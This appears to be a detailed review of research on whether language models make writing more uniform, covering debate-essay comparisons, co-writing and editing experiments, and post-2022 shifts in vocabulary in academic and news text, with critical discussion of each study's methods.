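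Both results can be right because the models had different tasks. A model given only a question has to choose a position, and often chooses a qualified one. When it is given someone's opinion, it only has to express that opinion, which it does more assertively than most people would.

The writers also differed. With AI help, those whose own paragraphs ranked at the 10th percentile for confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th gained only 2.6. Contributors to the New York Times presumably resemble the second group, so a model has little room to sound more confident than they do.

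### Reasons

Essays with the same main argument can still support it in different ways. To test this, Kim and colleagues looked for Times debates in which all five models and at least three people made the same main argument. They found 16 such debates, with 62 human essays and 80 model essays. People and models gave about the same number of reasons per essay, but 41.0% of the human reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models' reasons.

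This way of selecting debates probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. A debate qualified only if all five models agreed on the main argument, and models that agree on that may be especially likely to agree on the reasons. The Boston Review comparison used a looser rule, which took the most common main argument among people and the most common among models, even if the two differed. The gap was still 26 percentage points.

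The percentages also depend heavily on what counts as a match. If only equivalent reasons count, and strongly overlapping ones don't, the share of unique reasons in the Times debates rises to 94.9% for people and 60.6% for models. The gap between them barely changes, from 32 percentage points to 34. It is therefore fairly safe to say that models repeat one another's reasons more than people do, but not that nine in ten of the models' reasons are strictly repeats.

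Models sometimes give similar reasons for opposite conclusions. In a debate on doping in sport, one model essay argued for legalization because drug testing favors wealthy athletes, who can afford substances that escape detection. Another argued against legalization because wealthy nations would have better drugs. Kim and colleagues compared essays on opposite sides of 26 debates, using model essays from the diversity condition. On average, 12.7% of the reasons in a pair of opposing model essays had a match in the other essay, compared with 6.5% in pairs of human essays.

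Model essays also overlapped more than human essays when they argued the same side, at 60% to 66% compared with 35% to 41%. Overlap between essays on opposite sides was about a fifth of the same-side level for models and about a sixth for people. Models repeat reasons more in general, and there is little sign that they are especially prone to reusing them across sides. Equivalent reasons on opposite sides were rare in both groups, at under 1%.

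### Specific cases and unnamed research

People and models also seemed to give different kinds of reasons. Human contributors tended to refer to a particular case or measure. One used Hurricane Sandy to show what happens when governments neglect flood protection, and another recommended bicycle lanes separated from cars by a physical barrier. The models relied more on general principles and unnamed research. For instance, Claude supported a point about sex offenders with "Research indicates", and there is no named study in Gemini's summary of Claude's reason.

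The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the evidence from the counts. The researchers gave Gemini sets of human and model reasons without saying which were which, and asked it to describe how they differed in features such as framing and type of evidence. Since the instructions required at least two contrasts, Gemini would have reported some even if the sets had been very similar. The researchers did not count how many reasons in each group were specific. Some of their examples are also debatable. They call GPT's suggestion to make crime laboratories independent of the police and prosecutors an "abstract solution", but a legislator could turn it into a bill.

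The instructions to the models may also have contributed. A model that has to supply evidence but cannot look anything up is less likely to be wrong if it mentions research in general than if it names a study it may have misremembered. Human contributors could check their sources, and they often had cases from a long career to draw on.

Essays that give generic reasons can still contain plenty of evidence. Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on a model used more statistics and expert opinion in their essays, while people who wrote without one drew more on personal experience. Models may therefore seem rather well informed compared with ordinary writers, but they seem vague compared with invited experts.

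### The order of an essay

To compare structure, Kim and colleagues used Gemini to label each paragraph by its role, such as thesis, support, rebuttal or proposal. In the models' Times essays, a supporting paragraph led straight to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people. People more often continued with another supporting paragraph (50.5% against 36.0%). The Boston Review essays showed the same two differences. The researchers conclude that models follow a more fixed arc from a direct claim through support to a proposal.

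Paragraph roles are hard to label. Two researchers gave the same role or roles to only 54% of a sample of 83 paragraphs, and Gemini matched their agreed answer for 51%. Random labeling mistakes would tend to hide a difference between people and models, so they probably don't explain a gap this large. Systematic mistakes could explain it if Gemini labels a tidy paragraph by a model differently from a loose one by a person that has the same role.

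The results also show that models differ from people on average, but that alone doesn't show convergence. After a supporting paragraph, a guess that more support comes next would be right 50.5% of the time for people and 36.0% for models, so the models are harder to predict at this point in an essay. Models reach proposals sooner, and in short essays they favor the sequence of thesis, support and proposal, which makes up 5.8% of their three-paragraph runs, compared with 1.6% for people. But the sequence almost disappears for both groups in the Boston Review essays, which suggests that it is partly a way of fitting an argument into 350 words.

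Inoshita and colleagues measured spread directly, although for revised essays. They had GPT-5-mini improve 1,375 student essays on two topics, and GPT-5 then scored the structure of each. Revision removed 70% to 78% of the variance in cohesion, meaning how well an essay holds together, but increased the variance in the number of perspectives considered. The second result is encouraging but limited, because the scores cannot show whether the essays considered the same perspectives as one another.

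### When models are asked for variety

Explicitly asking the models for variety worked quite well for main arguments. The unique rate within a single model's set of essays was 45.0% for GPT, 53.2% for MiniMax, 58.5% for Claude, 62.6% for DeepSeek and 82.4% for Gemini. The human figure is 61.9%, slightly lower than before because it includes every contributor to a debate instead of samples of up to five. DeepSeek was about as varied as a panel of people, and Gemini was much more varied.

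A varied set of essays may still miss much of what people say. A typical model covered only 50% to 55% of the distinct main arguments that people had made. All five models together covered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several contributors shared but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made. Between 40% and 52% of a model's main arguments matched nothing that any contributor had written. Kim and colleagues take these results as evidence that prompting only partly restores the range found in human essays.

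The data also provide a rough human baseline for these figures. If 65.3% of human main arguments are unique in samples of up to five, then only 34.7% match the main argument of anyone else in the same debate. A single model, writing about five essays, covered more than half. By this measure, a model told to vary its arguments matched a given contributor's main argument more often than the other contributors did. Editors may well avoid inviting two people who will say the same thing, which would lower the human figure, so an independent second panel might do better. Even so, the baseline makes "only about half" a less damning result. Other people may also make arguments that none of the roughly five contributors made.

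The diversity instructions balanced the sides almost perfectly, with 49.6% of essays in support, but they restored less variety in other respects. Only 66.4% of the essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1% of human essays. In the debates with a shared main argument, the unique rate for reasons rose from 9.1% to 22.9%, about half the human rate.

Giving the models a contributor's position, background and tone helped less. When one model wrote as several different people who shared a main argument, an average of 18.4% of its reasons were unique. MiniMax varied the most, at 22.2%. When all five models wrote as the same person, 6.8% of the reasons were unique. Each model wrote only one essay per contributor, so this overlap could not have come from the researchers selecting the most typical essay. That also addresses the doubt that such selection explained the overlap in the default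 condition.

### Invited experts as a baseline

Editors commissioned every human essay in the comparison, and they would have had good reason to choose people who disagreed, since a debate in which five contributors say the same thing is not worth printing. The human unique rates therefore describe a well-chosen panel, and five members of the public who answered the same question might repeat one another much more.

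Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on how the model essays would be used. Editors who filled their opinion pages with them would be giving up this kind of panel, so the comparison is fair in that case. The panel is too high a standard for someone who would otherwise have written an ordinary letter to the editor.

The position-guided essays partly test whether the people were more varied only because they had different backgrounds. If so, giving a model those backgrounds should have produced much the same variety of reasons, but it closed less than a third of the gap. However, a short description is a poor substitute for a career, and the test covers only reasons, because the models were given the main argument.

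The British experiment by Röttger and colleagues avoids this problem because no editor chose its participants for their disagreements. Readers' ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied significantly less on 22 of 29 attributes, including political opinion, emotion and the writer's apparent education. The standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5, a drop of about 28% in the variance. This was partly because AI help changed readers' impressions of weak writers more than of strong ones. The ratings measure how readers perceived the writers and their opinions, so they cannot show whether ordinary people's reasons are as varied as those of Times contributors.

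### Older debates and the models' training data

Some of the original debates may be in the models' training data, and the effect on the results is hard to predict. A model that had memorized a whole debate could draw on all its arguments, but five models that had memorized the same prominent essay would all tend to repeat it. Hindsight could also be a problem, because public opinion on some of these questions has settled since the contributors wrote, and a model may lean toward the eventual consensus even when told to ignore it.

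To check whether memory or hindsight could explain the main result, Kim and colleagues looked separately at the six most recent Boston Review forums, from May 2025 to February 2026. People's main arguments were unique 84.0% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the models. This gap of 48 percentage points makes either explanation unlikely.

This check is imperfect because only Gemini's training data clearly ended before all six forums appeared. For GPT and Claude, only one forum clearly appeared after the cutoff, and the makers of DeepSeek and MiniMax don't disclose their cutoff dates. The models' unique rate on these six forums was also nearly twice the 18.4% for all 61. With so few forums, the difference could be chance, but familiarity with older debates may also have made the models somewhat more alike. On the other hand, some contributors in 2025 and 2026 may have used AI, which would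 make the human essays more like the models' and shrink the gap.

### Variety and quality

A unique argument is not necessarily a good one. In the cleanliness debate, only one contributor argued that the rules of suburban life are futile and that grace comes from accepting life's messiness. That argument might not help a reader who wants to know how often to wash. Kim and colleagues don't claim that the human essays are more accurate or persuasive, and most of the automatic graders they tried preferred the models' essays.

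But a rare argument can be useful to a debate even if it isn't the best one. On whether overcrowded national parks should restrict access, one of the four human contributors proposed higher entrance fees, which would reduce crowding and pay for overdue maintenance. None of the five models made this its main argument, even when asked for variety. All five argued for restricted access with reservations, which none of the four people proposed. A reader would benefit from both ideas but would find only one in either set of essays.

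## Experiments in which people write with a model or have it edit their text

The models in the debate comparison wrote their essays alone. Someone who writes with a model can reject or rework its suggestions, so their text may be much less uniform. Researchers can test this directly by deciding who gets a model and comparing those people's writing with that of people who write unaided.

### Accepting suggestions

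*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind, run between March and July 2023. The researchers hired 38 native English speakers with experience in writing or copyediting to write essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a participant wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When writing with a model, participants could press a key to see five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The experiment produced 100 essays of each kind.

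When the writers asked for suggestions, they accepted one about 70% of the time, and the models supplied about a third of the text. To compare content, Padmakumar and He had GPT-3.5 list each essay's key points, then measured how much the wording of these points overlapped between essays on the same topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The increase with InstructGPT is statistically significant but is only about 8%. The increase with GPT-3 could easily be chance.

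Writers accepted GPT-3's suggestions as often as InstructGPT's, and GPT-3 supplied slightly more of the text, so whether a model's help makes essays alike depends on what it suggests. InstructGPT's five continuations overlapped with one another nearly twice as much as GPT-3's did (0.20 compared with 0.11), so its users had less variety to choose from.

The phrases people typed themselves were as varied as those in unaided essays. The extra repetition came from text they accepted from the model. This suggests that a single session doesn't make people's own phrasing more uniform, though using a model every day for years still might.

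Autocomplete offers less text at a time, but its suggestions appear without the writer asking. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested autocomplete on 60 Indians and 58 Americans, who each wrote four short texts in English. Three were about favorites, one each on a food, a celebrity and a festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. For 65 of the participants, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words whenever they paused.

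With suggestions, the average cosine similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. This increase of 0.44 standard deviations was larger than the increase among Indians (0.26) or among Americans (0.33). A classifier's accuracy at telling the two nationalities apart fell from 90.6% to 83.5%. For the emails alone, which rarely mention food or festivals, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. This suggests that style changed as well as subject matter, although there were only 118 emails.

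Some of the lost detail was cultural. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, called it "a time filled with happiness and warmth". But the suggestions had little effect on which festival people chose. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first, yet 13.9% of Indian participants with suggestions wrote about it, compared with 12.5% of those without.

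The evidence that Indians moved toward American style is weaker than the evidence that the two groups became more alike. When only the Indians had suggestions, similarity between the groups rose by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 when only the Americans had them. However, the Indians took more of their text from GPT-4o (53% compared with 42%), so they would probably have moved further even if its style had been equally foreign to both groups.

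Suggestions also led the Indian participants to use a more varied vocabulary within each text. Without suggestions, Indians repeated words more than Americans did. With them, the difference disappeared, which made the two groups harder to tell apart.

The statistical tests in this study make its results look more certain than they are. The 24 Indians who wrote unaided produced texts that form 1,104 pairs, and Agarwal and colleagues treat these pairs as independent observations even though each person appears in many of them. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, address this problem by recalculating their results with each participant left out in turn.

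### Drafting with a chatbot

Jo and Raghavan also gave people more freedom. In their first study, 200 people had up to five minutes to plan a short story and about 20 minutes to write it. In the second, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half the participants in each study had a chatbot running GPT-5 Mini. They had to use it at least once but could ignore its answers.

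Most participants asked the chatbot for a complete draft (91% of those writing stories and 83% of those writing pitches). These drafts were very alike. Many of the story drafts opened with "I woke up in", even though the participants had planned their plots before they could use the chatbot. People then revised the drafts heavily. On embedding measures, the chatbot's first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted.

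Editing removed much of the sameness, but not all. Jo and Raghavan compared the final texts with unaided ones using seven kinds of embeddings, and the texts written with the chatbot were significantly more alike in 19 of 28 tests. The stories written with it were hardly more alike in wording than the unaided ones, so the remaining similarity was probably in plot, structure or tone. The camera pitches, which had to mention the same product features, were still more alike in wording when written with the chatbot.

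Participants may lack a reason to be original. To test this, Jo and Raghavan promised half of them a bonus for the most original texts and the other half a bonus for meeting a standard of quality. Among people writing pitches with the chatbot, those rewarded for originality produced more varied texts on six of the seven embedding measures. They also kept less of the chatbot's wording, a median of 67% compared with 87%. In the smaller story study, most differences were in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Participants also had to compete for the originality bonus, while anyone could earn the quality bonus, so competition itself may have made people try harder.

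People who kept little of the chatbot's wording wrote stories about as varied as unaided ones. However, they chose how much to keep, and may already have had unusual ideas that they didn't want to give up.

The same difficulty affects the most striking result from Abdulhai and colleagues. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, assigning 45 to write alone and giving the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly, for information or advice, or not at all. The rest had it generate much of their essay. These heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral on the question than essays by people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 40 in every 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 68 in every 100 heavily assisted ones would be.

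The researchers conclude that these essays fail to convey what their users actually think. That may well be true, but the experiment can't establish it. Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and those with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write for them. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% figure leaves out the light users. The questionnaire before the essay also didn't ask participants for their own answer to the question.

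The result is still plausible, because models writing alone about the Times debates also hedged more than people did. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who had written unaided. Light users gave ratings similar to those of unaided writers, and their essays were about as varied.

In all these experiments, a person leads the writing and the help they receive varies. The opposite arrangement becomes more important to study as models take over more of the work, so *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) starts with a writing process that a model mostly runs and examines at which stage a person can add the most variety.

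### Borrowing ideas

A model can also influence a text without supplying any of its wording. In the best-known study of this, Doshi and Hauser (2024) looked at short stories whose writers could get ideas from a model. Individual stories improved, but they became more similar to one another. Jo and Raghavan cite this as evidence that seeing a model's suggestions can make people's writing more alike even when they write it themselves.

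A model can make individual stories better while making them less varied as a group. Suppose ten people each have a different, mediocre idea, and a model offers all of them the same good one. If they all use it, each story improves, but all ten now share the same idea.

How much of the writing people leave to the model seems to matter here too. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes an experiment in which Chen and Chan (2024) had people produce advertisements with a model's help. The ads became more effective, but their similarity rose by 60% when the model ghostwrote them and by 32% when it reviewed ads that people had written.

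*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) provides the broadest estimate, combining 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. The tasks included listing uses for an object, solving a defined problem, writing and making visual art. A conference version of the review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations.

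An effect of this size is real but easy to miss. Suppose the similarity scores of assisted and unaided work follow bell curves of equal width. The chance that a randomly chosen piece of assisted work scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of unaided work is then

Φ(0.334 / √2) = 59%

compared with 50% if AI made no difference. Nobody could detect this from a few texts, although it could matter across millions of them.

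The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation, and weaker when they listed unusual uses for something like a paperclip. One likely reason is that a practical problem has fewer good answers, so people find it harder to reject a model's most obvious suggestions.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the convergence continues after people stop using AI. They told Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, that this evidence is "preliminary". It comes from a few studies that gave participants a new task without the model. It seems to conflict with Padmakumar and He's finding that the phrases writers came up with themselves were unaffected. But both results could be right, because people may keep thinking along the lines a model has suggested without copying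 its phrases.

Models sometimes add variety. Padmakumar and He cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2022) in which people who wrote with GPT-3 used a more varied vocabulary. When Kim and colleagues explicitly asked Gemini for different arguments, its main arguments were more varied than those of the human contributors. Someone who asks a model for ten conflicting ideas may therefore have a wider choice than they would have had alone. On average, though, using a model reduced variety in the experiments, perhaps because people usually ask for only one good idea.

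### Polishing a finished text

Having a model polish a text should be the mildest kind of help, since the person has already chosen the ideas and written the sentences. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. They used twelve instructions, such as to rephrase the text, make it more concise or improve its fluency. These models are now old, and newer ones may edit differently.

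The researchers gave each text a complexity score, the average of five measures. Among them were the proportion of different words, the number of words that occur only once, and the distance between words that belong together grammatically. They then compared the variance of these scores before and after rewriting. For two of the twelve instructions, the changes were:

| Model and instruction | Research abstracts | Reddit stories |
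|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16%* |
| Gemini Pro, correct syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, correct syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, correct syntax and grammar | +23%* | −24% |

\* Not statistically significant in the study's main test.

Ten of the twelve comparisons show a significant drop in variation in complexity, which Sourati and colleagues summarize as 21% to 50%. In one of the other two, Llama 3 made the abstracts more varied when it corrected their grammar. That increase was not statistically significant in the main test, but the researchers' second analysis of the same data suggests that it was real. Polishing usually makes texts more alike in complexity, but some combinations of model, instruction and text may do the opposite.

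The measure covers only part of style. Several of its components depend on a text's length, so some of the drop could come from rewrites being more similar in length than the originals. But Inoshita and colleagues, who used a quite different measure based on how well essays held together, found a much larger drop in variance when GPT-5-mini revised student essays.

### Clues about the writer

Readers and researchers can infer things about people from how they write. In their second study, Sourati and colleagues tested whether polishing hides these clues. They used texts by writers whose characteristics were known, including speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, 2,348 student essays and Facebook posts by 2,691 people. They trained classifiers to predict those characteristics from the original texts, then applied them to the polished versions.

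The scores below combine how often a classifier is right when it assigns a category and how many of that category's members it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Characteristic | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
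| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |

The classifiers weren't much better than guessing before the rewriting, so the small drops after it amount to about 85% of their advantage over guessing for age and between 36% and 52% for the other characteristics.

Some of these clues may have changed without disappearing. A classifier trained on original texts relies on signs that a model may have replaced with others, so one trained on rewritten texts might recover some of the accuracy. The mistakes also followed a consistent pattern that random loss of information would not produce. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the classifiers more often classified the writers as Democrats, as men and as older people.

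The third study looked at individual clues, such as the tendency of women in Congress to use more words for negative emotions than men do. This difference was clear in the original speeches but too small to distinguish from chance after rewriting. But the correlation between students' neuroticism and their use of such words was about as strong after rewriting (0.199) as before (0.190).

Sourati and colleagues somewhat overstate how many clues polishing erases, because they count a clue as lost if its correlation is no longer statistically significant, even if it has hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns, for instance, was already very weak at 0.064, and rewriting lowered it to 0.055, just below the threshold.

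### Whether polishing keeps the meaning

Sourati and colleagues report that polishing changes style but preserves meaning. In their data, 87% of the cosine similarities between an original and its rewrite were above 0.95. Four of the researchers rated 20 pairs of stories and gave them an average of 2.97 out of 3 for conveying the same information. A model can keep the meaning but lose the voice. In one example, a character tied to a chair could still turn from side to side, which became "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained" in the academic version.

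Abdulhai and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that models alter meaning even when asked only to correct grammar. They used 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback and the second draft the student wrote in response. They then had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same first drafts. The students' revisions were small and changed their essays in different ways. The models made much larger changes, which moved the essays' embeddings in a common direction, into a region that had contained no student essays.

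The two teams measured different things. Sourati and colleagues asked whether a rewrite was close to its original, while Abdulhai and colleagues asked whether it had moved further than a student would have moved it, and in which direction. A text can pass the first test and fail the second. If two embeddings are arrows of length 1, the distance between their tips is

distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine)

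so a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of about 0.32. With one kind of embedding, Abdulhai and colleagues report shifts of 0.24 and 0.35 for rewrites by two of the models. The teams used different software and calculations, so these figures are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that what one team calls preserved meaning and the other calls a large change could be changes of similar size.

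Neither measure detects a changed argument well. Removing "not" from an essay's conclusion reverses its meaning but would barely move its embedding. Making the whole essay more formal might move it further without changing any claim. The models did make the essays more formal. When asked for a general revision, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and added 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5% in most cases. Some of the common direction may therefore come from the models' usual style.

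The instructions also differed. Abdulhai and colleagues describe one type of revision as "minimal edits", but they prompted the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", and a model that followed that instruction would change a great deal. The grammar prompt was much narrower, and the changes were smaller. Without the expert's feedback, grammar revisions shifted the essays by 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal edits".

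The researchers emphasize the version in which the model received both the grammar prompt and the expert's feedback, which often concerned claims, evidence and reasoning. These instructions conflict, and a model that improved the evidence was arguably following instructions. With a second kind of embedding, adding the feedback roughly tripled the shift from grammar revisions, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5-mini.

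The kind of text may also have made a difference. A story about someone tied to a chair has no conclusion to reverse, and its details are easy to carry over. Changing a few words can reverse the position of an essay on self-driving cars, as happened when Claude Haiku swapped the drawbacks and the benefits in the student's essay. Abdulhai and colleagues support their claim about changed conclusions with examples like this, but they don't count how often a grammar revision changed an essay's position.

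The two studies suggest that asking a model only to correct grammar usually preserves the meaning but occasionally damages it badly. A request to rewrite, or a grammar request accompanied by advice about the argument, is much riskier. In either case, the writer has to check the conclusion.

### Whether writers change their minds

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether people who write with an opinionated model adopt its opinions or only include them in their text. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. The assistant's side affected the opinions in the posts, according to 500 independent judges, and also shifted the writers' own answers in a survey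 afterwards.

This is good evidence that a slanted writing assistant can influence what people say they think, at least briefly. The survey came right after the writing task, so the shift may have faded later. The researchers also chose the slant deliberately. An ordinary assistant that leans slightly toward a balanced answer would probably have a smaller effect, or make people more moderate.

The effect may also depend on the act of writing. Everyone in this experiment had to write about the disputed question, and some presented the assistant's argument as their own. Having to defend a position may change someone's mind more than occasionally seeing it in a chat. In everyday use, people ask chatbots about many things, so a slant on one question may seldom come up.

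## Changes in human writing and speech since 2022

Millions of people have had access to chatbots since late 2022, so any effect on human language should by now be visible outside experiments. Researchers have found large changes in published text and smaller ones in speech. It is hard to tell whether these changes come from models writing or editing the text, or from people picking up the models' wording. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) call this problem "human-authorship indeterminacy" in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*.

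Authors' own statements don't reliably show which papers were written with AI, because few authors make one. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that 3.61% of the 2025 papers on medRxiv, a website where medical researchers post papers before peer review, declared that a generative model had helped prepare them. The discussion sections of these papers were more likely to contain an em dash, which many readers associate with chatbots, than those of papers with no declaration, about 20% of which had one. If many authors in the second group had used a model without declaring it, one would expect fewer em dashes in papers whose authors explicitly denied using AI, but 24.6% of those had one. There were only 57 such papers, so the true figure could be between 15% and 37%, and some of the denials may be false.

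### Words that became more common in writing

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, examined 15.1 million abstracts of biomedical papers from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict what share of abstracts would contain it in 2024. They then compared the prediction, q, with the actual share, p:

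excess ratio = p / q

excess gap = p − q

The ratio is useful for finding rare words such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. Common words are easier to find by the gap. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio was modest, but it appeared in 5.2 more abstracts per hundred than predicted, a gap of 0.052.

Two years is a short period from which to project a trend, but when the researchers did the same calculation for each year from 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap above 0.01. The pandemic then produced large gaps, almost all for words about the pandemic itself, such as "coronavirus". In 2024, nearly all the words that jumped were style words, such as "showcasing", and no world event explains their sudden rise. Two-thirds of the style words were verbs.

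Kobak and colleagues used these gaps to estimate how many abstracts models had processed. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected because of models, then models processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Combining words raises this minimum. A group of 291 rarer words gave 13.6% and a group of ten common words gave 13.4%, so the researchers put the minimum for 2024 at 13.5%. This estimate doesn't count abstracts that a model edited without adding any of these words.

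The estimate is a true minimum only if the extra words came directly from models. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this from people adopting the words in their own writing, although they expect that effect to be much smaller and slower. The estimates also varied by country, from about 5% in the United Kingdom and Australia to about 20% in China, South Korea and Taiwan. This may be because authors who are less confident in English use models more, or because native speakers use them just as often but delete the words that sound odd.

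The way the words cluster suggests that models supplied many of them directly. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found that 1.3% of papers containing "delve" in 2022 also contained "underscore", compared with 59.3% in 2024. "Underscore" became about twelve times as common over that period, so the overlap would have risen to about 15% even if the two words had spread independently. The rest of the increase means that the same papers were acquiring both words. This is more likely if a model drafted or edited those papers than if researchers picked up words one at a time from their reading.

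*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Mak and Walasek, which compared 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the reports' vocabulary and formality changed, and their tone became more positive. To check whether models produce the same changes, Mak and Walasek also had GPT rewrite reports from before the release, and several of the changes appeared.

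Engineering writing has changed much as biomedical writing has. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) projected trends in word use from almost eight years of data, in a collection of 1.84 million articles. From March 2023 to the end of 2025, 31 words that language models use unusually often appeared in abstracts 82% more often than their earlier trend predicted. In 2025 alone, they appeared about twice as often as predicted. Academic prose might have become more formal in general, so Cokyasar also tracked four formal words that are not on published lists of such words, including "moreover" and "holistic". Their use fell 16% below trend. The 31 words also became more common in the main text of articles, rising 99% above trend in a sample of 12,866.

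In the engineers' writing, words that strengthen a claim, such as "clearly", also rose 20% above trend, while words that soften one, such as "may", fell 13%. This matters more to argument than the spread of "delve", because readers may give more weight to a finding stated without qualification. However, as Cokyasar points out, no comparable body of writing is unaffected by the tools, so the study cannot establish what caused any of these changes.

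News writing has changed less. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave a small version of GPT-4.1 the first half of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and had it complete them. Juzek then compared the completions with the journalists' originals and picked the 20 words that the model overused most in each language. In English, "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of about 100,000 completions, compared with 16 of the originals. Verbs with similar meanings were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

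Juzek then counted the top 20 words in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their use rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, with an average change of +15.1%. The changes ranged from −33.2% in Persian to +88.9% in Romanian, with English at +25.5%. Words that the model and journalists used equally often became 4.5% less common.

This comparison has a serious weakness. The news collection draws on different websites from year to year and stores shuffled sentences without recording their sources, so a rise could reflect a change of outlets. The comparison words correct for this only if a change of outlets would affect both sets of words equally. In the ten languages with data back to 2012, many of the favored words were already rising slightly before ChatGPT, though they rose faster afterward. This fits Juzek's view that models mostly speed up existing changes. Juzek does not claim that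 the 34 languages are becoming more alike.

### Whether writers are becoming more alike

All these studies count words, so they show that word use has shifted but not that texts have become more alike. Sourati and colleagues tested this directly by tracking how much texts from the same month differed in complexity, using the same five measures as in their polishing experiment. They collected stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, local news from the US website Patch, and abstracts of papers on language processing and computer vision from arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication.

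The study fitted a line to the variance in complexity before ChatGPT's release, then estimated whether the variance jumped at the release and whether its trend changed afterward. The figures are on the study's own scale, so they are mainly useful for comparing trends.

| Texts | Number | Trend before release | Jump at release | Change in trend after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | 80,238 | −0.0008 | −0.04* | −0.0014 |
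| Patch news | 379,583 | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0022 |
| Reddit stories | 318,490 | −0.0002* | +0.42* | −0.0021 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Variety began to fall, or fell faster, in all three sets, which is the best evidence so far that published writing is becoming more uniform. But the arXiv abstracts were already becoming more alike before ChatGPT, so something other than chatbots must explain the earlier part of their decline in variety. That decline became almost three times as steep after ChatGPT.

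Only Patch shows an immediate drop. That is odd if chatbots were the cause, because few local reporters can have adopted ChatGPT within weeks of its release. A change in the site's contributors or templates could have had the same effect. The later change in Patch's trend is barely significant and is based on only one year of data, because the Patch data end in November 2023, a year before the other two sets.

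Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the amount of AI text predicted how much writing varied later. They measured AI text with Binoculars, a detector that flags a text as machine-written when its words are unusually easy for a language model to predict. They then ran a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past allows. Earlier AI use helped to predict the variance on arXiv (p = 0.036) and Reddit (p = 0.002), but not on Patch (p = 0.114).

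The Reddit result is less convincing than its p-value suggests. The test predicted each month's variance from the previous 20 months of both series. That left about 62 months of data to estimate 41 quantities, and a statistical model with so many quantities to fit to so little data can easily match chance patterns. Most of those months also came before ChatGPT, when chatbots can have written few of the stories the detector flagged, so the fluctuations in its monthly count would mostly have come from false alarms. The researchers add that the detector is less reliable for texts written by a person and a chatbot together, which may be the most common kind.

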